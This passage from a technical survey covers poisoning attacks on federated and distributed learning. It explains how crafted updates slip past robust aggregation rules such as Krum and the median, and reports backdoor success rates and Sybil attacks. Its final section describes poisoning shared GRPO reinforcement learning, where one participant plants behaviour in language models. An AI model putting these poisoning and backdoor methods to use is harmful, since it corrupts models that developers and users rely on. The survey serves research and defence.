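The median worked well in the averaging example because many honest values were near the middle. Suppose instead that 495 honest participants hold −1 and 495 hold 1. The honest average is still 0, but ten attackers who send 1 give that value a majority and move the median to 1. The clipped average would shift by only 0.01.

Data on real devices often differs in this way, because people write about different things and hospitals treat different patients. The same problem then affects the whole of training. Suppose the squared differences between honest participants' gradients and their average are never more than $G^2$ on average. With a robust rule and a suitable step size, Allouah and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds of gradient descent

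$$\lVert \text{average honest gradient} \rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T}$$

where $C$ depends on the starting model and the loss function. A gradient of zero would mean that training had finished. More rounds shrink the second term but do nothing to the first. No other algorithm can avoid this entirely, because the best guarantee possible is an error of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\, G^2$$

This lower bound grows with the share of attackers and the differences between honest participants. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives such a bound from two training problems that have different best models but produce the same aggregated result in every round.

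Allouah and colleagues also propose nearest neighbour mixing as a remedy. Before applying a rule such as the median, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, including itself. In the divided example, each −1 becomes 0 and each 1 becomes about 0.02, so the median falls from 1 to 0.02. Mixing lowers the coefficients for Krum and the median to roughly $f/n$, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

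Mixing doesn't solve everything. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) allows honest gradients to spread further apart when their average is large, which the bound $G^2$ rules out. The largest share of attackers that any method can withstand is then

$$\frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

where $B$ measures how fast the spread grows. In a test on handwritten digits, where participants had extremely different data, four robust rules combined with mixing all failed once more than a quarter of participants were corrupt.

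Differences between participants' data can also make backdoors easier to plant. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) tested one attacker among ten participants and found that the backdoor worked more often as the data became less similar across participants. The effect was clearer on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

### Small changes that robust rules accept

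Early work on robust rules assumed that a harmful update would be far from the honest ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that it doesn't have to be. Theirs is the attack, mentioned earlier, that shifts each parameter's estimated mean $\mu_j$ by a small multiple of its standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The attackers all send

$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

The number $z$ has to be small enough that some honest values will probably lie further out. With 24 attackers among 50 participants, the attackers need two such honest values to form a majority of 26. About 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so attackers can use a $z$ of about 1.75, and the value they send will probably become the median.

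In the main CIFAR-10 test, about 20% of the 51 participants were attackers and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. Baruch and colleagues report the losses as percentages of that figure, which gives these approximate accuracies:

| Rule | Relative loss | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
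| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

With 5% of participants corrupt, Krum still lost 33%. Plain averaging did best because the honest participants diluted the shift, while Krum could adopt a malicious update in full. But a server can't safely go back to plain averaging, since a single attacker could send an enormous update.

A similar attack planted backdoors that made the model give the attackers' chosen label to images containing a certain pattern. On CIFAR-10, with 12 attackers among 51 participants, the backdoor worked 81% of the time against the trimmed mean, 84% against Bulyan and 95% against Krum, but only 7% against plain averaging. On handwritten digits, with different settings, it worked every time against plain averaging.

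The guarantees limit the result's distance from the honest average but not its direction, so a small error can still do a lot of damage if it reverses an update. Suppose the honest gradients for one parameter average 0.1 and have a standard deviation of 1. If attackers shift the result by −0.3, it becomes −0.2, and the server moves the parameter the wrong way. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this gap. Honest gradients tend to get smaller as training progresses, so reversing them should get easier.

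Attackers can do more damage if they know which aggregation rule the server uses. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019), the attackers first estimate which way each parameter would move without an attack, then design updates to push it the other way. Against the median and trimmed mean, they choose values just beyond the highest or lowest honest ones. Against Krum, they send nearly identical updates. Because these updates are so close to one another, Krum is more likely to select one of them.

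Fang and colleagues tested this with 20 attackers among 100 participants, who each held a different mix of classes. The table shows error rates for a neural network on handwritten digits:

| Rule | No attack | Attackers flip labels | Attackers know only their own devices | Attackers know every update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

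On images of tissue from cancer patients, attackers who had information only about their own devices raised the error rate from 17% to 69% with the trimmed mean and to 57% with the median. The attack was weaker when the attackers guessed the wrong aggregation rule. In a test with a simpler classifier, an attack designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error rate from 12% to 15%, while one designed for the trimmed mean raised it to 25%.

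The attacks generally became effective when more than about 10% to 15% of participants were corrupt. Fang and colleagues also tried removing the updates that most increased the loss on 100 trusted examples. When the server used the trimmed mean, this completely stopped the attack designed for that rule. When the server used Krum, removing those updates only reduced the error rate from 72% to 58%.

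### How many phones can an attacker control?

An attacker who needs 20% of a billion phones would have to control 200 million of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research on robust rules is unrealistic for this reason. A phone that an attacker can break into costs about $25, so even 0.01% of a billion phones would cost about $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to avoid antivirus software and keep up with changes to the app. Someone who already controlled that many phones could probably make more money by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

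The server also picks only a small share of phones for each round. Suppose ten phones out of a million are corrupt and the server picks 1,000 at random. Each corrupt phone has a 0.1% chance of being picked, so the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{10} \approx 1\%$$

The chance rises quickly as the attacker gets more phones:

| Corrupt phones among 1,000,000 | Average number per round | Chance of at least one |
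|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | Almost 100% |

An attacker with only ten corrupt phones has a 99% chance of having at least one selected in 500 rounds. That may be enough for model replacement if the server takes a plain average of the updates.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated up to 34,000 participants, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. In their introduction, they report that on handwritten characters, with plain averaging, poisoning data on 0.1% of devices reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while poisoning updates from 0.01% reduced it to 73.4%. In their results section, however, they give losses of about five percentage points for data poisoning and two for update poisoning, and it is unclear which figures are correct.

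Norm bounding, a simple defence that clips the overall size of each update, kept the loss to one percentage point or less at these shares of attackers. It did about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean with much less computing. In a 5,000-round test where 0.1% of participants poisoned updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while the loss under norm bounding was less than 5%. Limiting how much data each participant could use, another simple defence, was also very effective against data poisoning.

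Some robust rules reduce accuracy more than a realistic attack would. Without any attack, Krum reached only 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because it discarded all but one update in each round. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6%, and the median reached 84.2%.

### Doubts about the reassuring results

The conclusion that plain averaging is safe on phones depends heavily on the small rounds in these experiments. If 0.01% of phones are corrupt and the server picks 50, it has a 0.5% chance of picking a corrupt one. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that real systems may pick up to 5,000, which raises the chance to 39%. They acknowledge that larger rounds make update poisoning more effective against plain averaging. Their case for simple defences is much stronger, because those defences limit what a corrupt phone can do once the server picks it.

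They also measure an attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, so if an attack ruined the model halfway through training, the model's earlier accuracy would still count. This is reasonable if the server keeps old versions and has reliable test data, but the server can't keep using the best old version forever if the model has to keep learning.

The limits of 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning are informed guesses, based on earlier surveys and discussions among experts. *BadSampler* (2024) gives a similar list of practical settings but puts the limit for data poisoning at 10%, a hundred times higher. Other evidence suggests that corrupting even several percent of participants may do little general damage. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024), poisoning up to 5% of participants had a negligible effect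 on accuracy. Even with 40% of participants corrupt, the effect was small if each corrupt participant poisoned only a quarter of their data.

The main limitation is that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks meant to cause general damage. They note that flipping labels can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, even when similar attacks barely affect overall accuracy. Targeted attacks can also work with fewer participants than general ones. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) reports that label flipping by 4% of participants reduced recall for the targeted class on Fashion-MNIST by 10%. However, 4% is still 40 times the largest share of participants that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for data poisoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues criticise the wider literature for testing defences against only a few attacks and for treating data poisoning and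 update poisoning separately.

### Fake identities

In a Sybil attack, the attacker registers fake participants, so they may not need more real phones if the server accepts the fake ones. Suppose each of the ten attackers among a million phones registers 1,000 fake participants. These fakes make up about 1% of all participants, so a round of 1,000 includes about ten of them on average. With clipped values, they shift the result by about 0.01 per round, the same as ten attackers among 1,000 participants.

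Robust rules don't solve this problem, because they count messages, and one person can send many. Reaching the 20% in Fang and colleagues' tests would take 250,000 fake participants alongside a million honest ones, and a million fake participants, half the total, would be enough to defeat every rule. As with limits on each user's ratings, much depends on how hard it is to get new accounts. If each participant has to prove that it is a genuine phone running unmodified software, the attacker again has to buy or hack phones.

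Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that companies have already dealt with fake accounts. They argue that a company with millions of them should fix its identity checks before it starts using federated learning. This is sensible advice, but because of the assumption, their results don't apply to systems that anyone can join freely.

### Small groups of institutions

Fake identities are much less of a threat when the participants are a few hospitals or banks that know each other and have signed contracts. But each participant is a large share of the total, and all of them normally take part in every round. One corrupt hospital out of four is 25% of participants, a share that would be almost impossible for an attacker to reach among a billion phones.

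Shejwalkar and colleagues consider update poisoning unlikely when the participants are institutions, since an attacker would have to break into a professionally run system and stay there, or persuade an institution to break its contract. They also tested data poisoning by a small share of the institutions' customers and found no effect, even with plain averaging. The result was the same whether the corrupt customers were spread across 50 institutions or concentrated in a few.

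The danger is greater if all of one institution's data is bad. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* tested this by adding noise to the data of one of four medical centres. It measured errors in Hounsfield units, a CT scale on which air and water are 1,000 units apart. With plain averaging and the strongest noise, poisoning a centre with 21 patients led to average errors of 504 to 841 units at the other three. Poisoning the largest centre, with 29 patients, led to errors above 740 units at all the others. Using the median instead of the average often brought errors back to normal levels.

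A group of four participants has few aggregation rules to choose from. Among $n$ participants, Krum's guarantee requires fewer than $(n-2)/2$ attackers and Bulyan's at most $(n-3)/4$, so with four participants neither covers a single attacker. The median can handle one attacker out of four, but not two, since they would make up half the group.

### The same poison in centralised and federated training

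Fang and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons between centralised and federated training. They took 6,000 images of handwritten digits and used ten days of computing time to create 240 poisoned examples, equal to 4% of the clean data. They then trained the same kind of simple classifier both on one central dataset and across 100 participants, 20 of them corrupt. The corrupt participants trained normally on the data they had.

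With plain averaging, the harm closely followed the weight that the poison had in training. Each participant held about 60 clean examples. Putting all the poison on one device made up 80% of its data, but that device had only 1% of the influence on the shared model, so the poison's overall weight was about 0.8%. Calculating the other weights in the same way gives:

| Where the 240 poisoned examples were | Approximate weight | Error rate without poison | Error rate with poison |
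|---|---|---|---|
| One central dataset | 3.8% | 10% | 16% |
| Spread across 20 participants | 3.3% | 10% | 15% |
| On one participant's device | 0.8% | 10% | 11% |

With the median, trimmed mean and Krum, the poison raised the error rate by only one or two percentage points. But switching from plain averaging to Krum raised the error rate from 10% to 23% even without poison, a larger increase than any the poison caused.

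There is little other direct evidence. In a conference poster, Mohammed reports attack success rates of 9% to 14% in centralised training and 3% to 4% in federated training. The tests used datasets with ten classes, where a random guess has a 10% chance of matching any given label, so the attack may barely have worked in either setting. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) covered only federated training and found that relabelling pictures of circles as donuts had little effect unless the attackers relabelled most of the circles held by all participants.

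Federated training doesn't always reduce the poison's weight. If the 20 corrupt participants in Fang and colleagues' test had each deleted their clean data and kept only 12 poisoned examples, those examples would have had 20% of the influence on the shared model. The server could instead weight participants by how much data they have, which would bring the poison's share back to about 5%. But the server can't see the data, so a dishonest participant could claim to have more.

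## Whether control of updates does more harm than control of data

A participant who can alter updates is at least as powerful as one who can only poison data, because they can train on any false data they like and send the resulting update. With plain averaging, they seem to be much more powerful. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' single attacker planted a backdoor in one round by replacing the model, but failed to do so by poisoning data. However, an experiment with one set of poisoned data can't rule out that better data would have worked. Theorists have also tried to answer the question with proofs, and their answers depend on what they measure.

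### Turning a false update into false data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, showed that for some learners, false data can do whatever a steady series of false updates can. They studied personalised federated learning, in which each participant $n$ has a local model $\theta_n$ and the server keeps a shared model $\rho$. In its simplest form, training minimises

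$$\sum_n \Big[ L_n(\theta_n) + \lambda \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2 \Big]$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on the participant's own data and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the local and shared models attract each other. In every round, each participant sends the gradient of the second term, which pulls $\rho$ toward their local model.

Suppose an attacker sends false gradients that settle at a fixed value $g$ and bring the shared model to a target $\theta^*$. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that some dataset would bring the shared model as close to $\theta^*$ as the attacker likes, even if the attacker then follows the rules. The construction has two steps:

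1. Find a local model that pulls on the shared model exactly as the false gradients did. This is $\theta^* - g/(2\lambda)$.
2. Make up examples, label them with that model's answers, and add more until training reliably reproduces it.

In the averaging example, one attacker among 1,000 participants sent 5,000 to make the average 5. In the personalised version, the same attacker needs a local model of 5,000, and gets one by holding values of 5,000. If all values must lie between −1 and 1, no dataset can produce that model. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that anyone who supplies enough data can train their local model to have any parameters they choose. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that this assumption holds for linear and logistic regression. In logistic regression, examples of limited size with ordinary labels can produce parameters of any size, so restricting the data doesn't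 protect the learner as it does for an average. The attacker may need a great many examples, though.

The theorem also assumes that the losses are convex, the learning rate is constant and the false gradients converge. It therefore describes where training ends up and doesn't cover a sudden attack, such as replacing the model just before someone uses it. To build the dataset, the attacker must work out $g$, which requires knowing how strongly the honest participants' updates will push the model the other way.

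For linear regression, a single poisoned example is enough. Its size must grow in proportion to the number of participants $N$, and its label in proportion to $N^2$, so a basic check for outliers would catch it. The attacker could instead use on the order of $N^2$ examples of ordinary size, or roughly a million for 1,000 participants.

The main experiment used handwritten digits, with ten honest participants holding 6,000 images each. One attacker wanted the shared model to label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on, with 9 becoming 0. The attacker first did this with false gradients, estimating the other participants' updates much as Bhagoji and colleagues' attacker did. Farhadkhani and colleagues then converted the attack into data. They generated images for which the attacker's model assigned the labels almost equal probability, because these reveal the most about where its boundaries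 lie. Adding 2,000 of them to the 60,000 honest images was enough to make the shared model mislabel every digit as intended. These images contained pixel values that no real image could have. A version with valid pixels worked equally well but needed far more data.

The attack succeeded because a squared distance puts no limit on one participant's pull. When Farhadkhani and colleagues used the plain distance instead, which limits each participant's pull to $\lambda$, the false gradients no longer gave the attacker control. The equivalence still holds in that case, but the harm that data can reproduce is much smaller.

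The theorem generally does not cover deep neural networks. Many different parameter settings compute the same function, so the data cannot determine a single local model. The argument can apply to a network's last layer if the other layers are fixed and the attacker can create inputs with whatever features they need.

Farhadkhani and colleagues present their result as a reply to Shejwalkar and colleagues, who consider false updates unrealistic on phones because the attacker has to break into the devices. For the learners that the theorem covers, the attacker does not need to break in. The reply is good in principle, but the experiment had one attacker among eleven participants, a far larger share than anyone could get among a billion phones.

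Because of the equivalence, known limits on defences also apply to data poisoning. If $F$ of $N$ participants supply false data, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between honest participants. With ten attackers among 1,000 participants, this bound is about 1% of that disagreement.

### The error that remains after training

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether defending against arbitrary updates is overkill if attackers can realistically only poison data. They compared the best guarantees that a server can offer in the two cases. Suppose $f$ of $n$ participants are corrupt, and $G^2$ again limits how much honest participants' gradients differ. Even if the attackers only poison their data, no method that learns from gradients can guarantee to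 bring the honest participants' loss closer to its minimum than the order of

$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{G^2}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They then proved that a server using the trimmed mean can achieve an error of the same order against attackers who send anything they like. For this to work, honest participants have to send a running average of their recent gradients, known as momentum, which smooths out the noise.

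The earlier example of 990 participants who send 0 and ten who send 1 shows why false data is enough to reach this limit. The server can't tell whether the ten are attackers or honest people with unusual data, and attackers could create either situation by holding false values. Being able to send 5,000 wouldn't help them against a server that discards such messages.

The guarantees on speed are also similar. Part of the training time goes on averaging out random noise in the gradients, and the number of rounds this takes is proportional to

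$$\frac{1+f}{n}$$

With ten attackers among 1,000 participants, this part takes about 11 times as many rounds as with none, whichever kind of poisoning they use. The guarantee against false updates has one extra factor, the condition number, which is large when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, so the two rates match only when that factor is modest. Farhadkhani and colleagues suspect the factor is unavoidable for the class of problems they study, but haven't proved it.

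They also considered an attacker who corrupts $b$ of the $m$ examples on every honest participant's device, as well as all the data of $f$ participants. The best possible error is then of order

$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{G^2}{\mu} + \frac{b}{m} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradients of one participant's own examples vary. Suppose the attacker can corrupt 1% of all the data. Taking over 1% of the participants does more harm if people differ a lot from one another, and corrupting 1% of everyone's examples does more if each person's own data varies a lot. (Concentrating the poison on one device did less harm in Fang and colleagues' test because that device had so little influence.)

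Setting $n = 1$ and $f = 0$ turns this into centralised training, with an error of order $(b/m)\,\sigma^2/\mu$. A pooled dataset contains the differences between its contributors, so its $\sigma^2$ includes their $G^2$. A central learner that pools everyone's data and ignores where it came from therefore has no better worst-case guarantee than a federated server with a good robust rule, if the attacker controls the same share in each. The server needs that rule because one false update can do unlimited harm under plain averaging.

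### A gap on unseen data

A model can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found that false updates can make this problem worse than false data can. They measured it through uniform stability, which describes how much a trained model depends on any single example. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two versions of the honest participants' data that differ in one example, and let $A(S)$ be the model that training produces from $S$. Training is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every test input $z$,

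$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S); z) - \ell(A(S'); z)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The average difference between the loss on training data and on new data is then at most $\varepsilon$. Intuitively, a model that barely changes when one example changes can't have memorised its examples.

Boudou and colleagues studied a robust rule called SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging). The server looks at every group of $n-f$ updates, chooses the group whose members vary least in their most variable direction, and averages it. If each update is a single number, this is the group with the smallest variance. SMEA has some of the strongest known guarantees on training loss, but it is impractical with many participants. With $n = 30$ participants and $f = 14$ attackers, the server would have to compare about 145 million groups in every round.

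For convex losses, the attackers worsen stability by an amount proportional to the number of training steps. Leaving out constants, the remaining factor is

$$\frac{f}{n-f} \;\text{ (false data)} \qquad\text{and at least}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}} \;\text{ (false updates)}$$

The second result applies when at least a third of the participants, but fewer than half, are corrupt. With 30 participants, the factors are:

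| Attackers among 30 | False data | False updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 2.6 |

Including the constants from the proofs makes the gap considerably smaller. Ignoring a small term for the changed example itself, 14 attackers can cause at most 1.75 units of instability with false data and at least 2.3 with false updates. The gap is much wider in larger groups where nearly half the members are attackers. With 498 attackers among 1,000, the bounds are about 2.0 for false data and 6.6 for false updates.

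### How false updates create the gap

The proof uses two abilities that a data poisoner lacks. One is sending values that no data could produce. Suppose eight of the 16 honest participants send 1 and the other eight send −1, so the honest average is 0 and the variance is 1. The 14 attackers all send 2.51. Together with two of the honest participants who sent 1, they form a group of 16 with a variance of only 0.25. SMEA chooses this group and returns 2.32, although no honest value is above 1.

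Attackers who control updates can also react to what the honest participants send. Suppose changing one training example lowers one honest value to slightly below 1. The attackers notice and send an enormous number instead. SMEA then discards all the attackers' values and averages the 16 honest ones, so changing one example moves the update from 2.32 to almost exactly 0. The same thing happens at every step.

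An attacker would have little reason to do exactly this, but uniform stability is a worst-case measure, so the attack counts as long as it is possible. The attackers also have to see other participants' messages before sending their own, which participants in federated learning normally can't do.

Attackers who poison only their data can't send 2.51 if every real example gives a gradient between −1 and 1. They also have to fix their data before training starts. But they can exploit the way SMEA switches between groups. Suppose three participants, one of them corrupt, send 0, −1 and 0.99. SMEA picks the closest two, 0 and 0.99, and returns about 0.5. If the first participant has ten examples and the gradient of one changes from 0 to −1, that participant sends −0.1 instead. The closest two are now −0.1 and −1, and the result is −0.55. A plain average would have moved by only 0.03. Protection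 against outliers therefore makes the result more sensitive to a change in one example, even when everyone computes their updates correctly, and Boudou and colleagues know of no robust rule that avoids this.

Numerical tests of the theory used 15 participants, one to seven of them corrupt, with one example each and five training steps. With false data, the gap between training loss and loss on new data closely matched the theoretical limit. False updates made the gap substantially larger for every number of attackers. These tests used the artificial worst case from the proofs, so they don't show how large the gap would be for a neural network trained on real data. In that worst case, the gap is also much smaller than the stability figures, which have to be divided by $4(n-f)$ to get it, or by 64 in the example with 14 attackers.

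Nobody has proved a comparable gap when fewer than a third of the participants are corrupt. With ten attackers among 1,000 participants, the factor for false data is about 0.01. For false updates, the proven lower bound is almost the same and the upper bound is about 0.1, again ignoring constants. False updates could therefore be ten times as harmful as false data, or hardly more harmful. This uncertainty matters because most realistic attacks on large federated systems would involve far fewer than a third of the participants.

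### Why the results are compatible

The proofs measure different things under different assumptions:

| Source | What it compares | How participants get data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | The shared model that training settles on | Fixed datasets | False data can match false updates that converge |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024 | How close the loss gets to its minimum | Fresh examples every round in the main result | Guarantees of the same order |
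| Boudou and colleagues, 2026 | Dependence on single examples, and the resulting error on new data | Fixed datasets | False updates are worse if at least a third of participants are corrupt |

The server needs a good estimate of which way to move the model to reduce the training loss, and in the worst case false data can spoil that estimate about as badly as false updates can. False updates can do more harm to stability, which depends on how much the result of training changes when one example changes. Attackers who control only data still send gradients of an ordinary loss function, which limits that change, whereas made-up updates have no such limit.

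Whether training is offline or online also matters. In the main 2024 result, honest participants draw new examples in every round, so the model cannot memorise a fixed set, and the bound applies directly to the loss on the distribution those examples come from. In Boudou and colleagues' setting, participants reuse the same examples throughout, so the training loss can differ from the loss on new data.

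Boudou and colleagues also object that the 2022 equivalence covers only servers that add up updates without a robust rule. They are right about the server, although the theorem includes versions that limit each participant's influence. Even with those versions, the theorem doesn't show that false data can do as much harm as false updates against a rule such as SMEA.

If false updates are the greater danger, a server could try to rule them out. Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs that each update comes from a dataset the participant committed to before training. This is a much stronger check than a proof that the update is within a size limit. An attacker could then only falsify data, but the server would still need a robust rule to handle the false data.

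### Poison that could pass for honest data

In the attacks discussed so far, the false data could be as unusual as the attacker liked. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) examines how much harm an attacker can do using only examples that honest participants might have supplied. Its result applies to any learning algorithm, whatever defences it includes.

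Suppose $k$ of $m$ participants are corrupt, and training without an attack has a probability $u$ of producing some bad outcome, such as a model that misclassifies a particular image. When it is a corrupt participant's turn to send an example, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw an example from that participant's honest data distribution.
2. Simulate the rest of training, with random honest examples from everyone.
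3. If the simulation ends in the bad outcome, send the example. Otherwise, draw another and try again.

In rejection sampling, every example the attacker sends could have come from an honest source and has its usual label, but the attacker favours examples that tend to lead to a bad outcome.

If the attacker controlled every participant, this method would make the bad outcome certain, so it would multiply the probability by $1/u$. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that controlling a random share $k/m$ of the participants multiplies it, on average, by at least $(1/u)^{k/m}$. Some choice of participants must do at least as well as the average, so there is always an attack that raises the probability to at least

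$$u^{\,1-k/m}$$

If a tenth of the participants are corrupt, a probability of 5% rises to about 6.7%. If half are corrupt, a probability of 1% rises to 10%.

These figures assume unlimited computing power. The formal theorem for an efficient attack guarantees slightly less:

$$u^{\,1-pk/m} - \varepsilon$$

The attacker can make $\varepsilon$ as small as they like, but the running time grows as a polynomial in $M/\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the total length of all the messages. The number $p$ limits how far the distribution of a corrupt participant's messages may be from the honest one. At $p = 1$ there is no limit. At $p = 0.5$, roughly half of the messages still have to be honest, and the 5% chance rises only to about 5.8%, before subtracting $\varepsilon$.

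The attacker must be able to sample from every participant's data distribution, including the honest ones', and to simulate the training algorithm to the end. They must also know the messages sent so far, or at least their effect on the shared model. Because knowing the effect is enough, secure aggregation wouldn't stop them. If the server makes random choices when it combines the messages, the attacker may need to know those too. They also have to choose which participants to corrupt before training begins. With $u = 0.05$, the first poisoned example takes about 20 complete simulations of training on average, which would be impractical for a large neural network.

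The bound is a minimum, and attacks on a particular learner can make a bad outcome far more likely than it guarantees. Suppose the averaging learner receives 1,000 honest values drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and the bad outcome is an estimate above 0.03, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. An attacker who controls a tenth of the participants can make the bad outcome almost certain by sending 1 every time. The theorem is more informative about learners with strong defences. It shows that if the probability of a bad outcome is 5% without an attack, no defence can keep it below about 6.7% under attack.

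The $u^{1-k/m}$ result is much less informative about backdoors. A model has practically no chance of learning an attacker's secret trigger from honest data, so $u$ is close to zero, and $u^{1-k/m}$ is too unless the attacker controls nearly all participants. To plant a backdoor, the attacker normally has to supply examples that honest participants wouldn't.

Mahloujifar and colleagues' attacker sends only plausible data but chooses each example after seeing how training is going, whereas Boudou and colleagues' data poisoner has to fix the whole dataset in advance. A proof that every update came from data committed before training would therefore stop the first attacker from reacting to training, even though every example could be genuine.

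## Large language models trained across many independent machines

In federated learning, each participant usually trains a complete model, which a phone can do only if the model is small. Large language models need far more memory and computing power than most participants have. Projects that train them over the internet divide the work in several ways, and how they divide it determines what a dishonest participant can corrupt.

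In data-parallel training, each participant has a full copy of the model, trains it on different text and shares the resulting update, much as in a federated round. In layer-split training, or pipeline parallelism, each participant holds only some of the model's layers. Each group of layers passes its outputs, called activations, to the next group, and gradients travel back. In shared reinforcement learning, participants use the current model to write answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that earn high rewards.

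| How the work is divided | What participants send | What a dishonest participant can corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model on different data | Updates | The whole update |
| Layers on different machines | Activations and gradients, sometimes parameters | Their own layers, and the signals that other layers learn from |
| Shared answers | Text | The examples that the model learns from |

Shared reinforcement learning is the closest to ordinary data poisoning, because participants send only text. But they also have the current model, so an attacker can adapt the poison at every step.

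### One owner or many

A company can divide training in these ways without involving outsiders. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs, splitting both the data and the layers among them. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Meta had to handle these faults, but it did not have to guard against GPU owners trying to sabotage the model.

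The same applies if a company trains one model across several data centres. An intruder has more places to break in, but outsiders still can't send updates. Someone who poisons web pages before the company collects them gains nothing from the distance between the machines.

Suppose 100 machines each hold ten of the 1,000 values in the averaging example and report their own averages, which a server then combines. If one company owns all the machines and the attacker supplies ten values of 1, the result shifts by 0.01, however the company distributes those values. If the attacker owns one of the machines, they can report an average of 500 and shift the result by 5, because the server accepts the report without checking it. Limiting reports to the range −1 to 1 reduces the shift to 0.01.

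### Runs that outsiders could join

Some earlier projects trained language models over the internet but approved every participant. One of them produced INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on up to 14 machines with eight GPUs each. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a 1.2-billion-parameter model that people could help pretrain without registration or approval, the first such model its authors knew of.

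Three larger runs followed. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports on reinforcement learning with a 32-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model pretrained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Avraham and colleagues' run, Pluralis-8B, lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and used 500 billion tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Who took part | What outsiders did | Main checks |
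|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Volunteers with various GPUs | Wrote answers | Recomputing a sample of the work |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | At least 70 participants, 16.9 per round on average | Trained full copies | Scoring updates by their effect on the model |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, about 60 at a time | Ran the middle layers | Screening machines before they joined |

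None of these runs relied entirely on outsiders. In INTELLECT-2, trusted machines did all the training and checked the answers. The company behind Pluralis-8B ran the first and last groups of layers itself, and only its own machines could average the parameters. Only 208 of the 612 applicants, counted by internet address, were admitted at least once, and most rejections happened because the run was full.

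Covenant-72B gave outsiders the most influence over the parameters. An average round had 16.9 participants, so each had about 6% of the influence on the shared model. That is roughly 600 times the share of phones that Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could realistically use for update poisoning. But each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are very expensive. The group was closer in size to a few dozen hospitals than to a network of phones, but its members didn't have to know or trust each other.

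### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

A common method of reinforcement learning is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and properly formatted and 0 if not. Each answer then gets an advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every word of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

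Because the same number applies to the whole answer, training can't separate a correct solution from anything else the answer contains. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) used this to poison a group of four participants, one of them malicious. Each participant trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on everyone's answers to maths or coding problems. Each iteration had 32 questions, with 12 answers to each.

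Within 20 iterations, the attacker could make the planted behaviour appear in more than 60% of the honest models' answers. An irrelevant phrase appeared in almost 100% of their answers after about 40 iterations. Models with 3 billion parameters were also vulnerable, though most of the attacks took longer to work.

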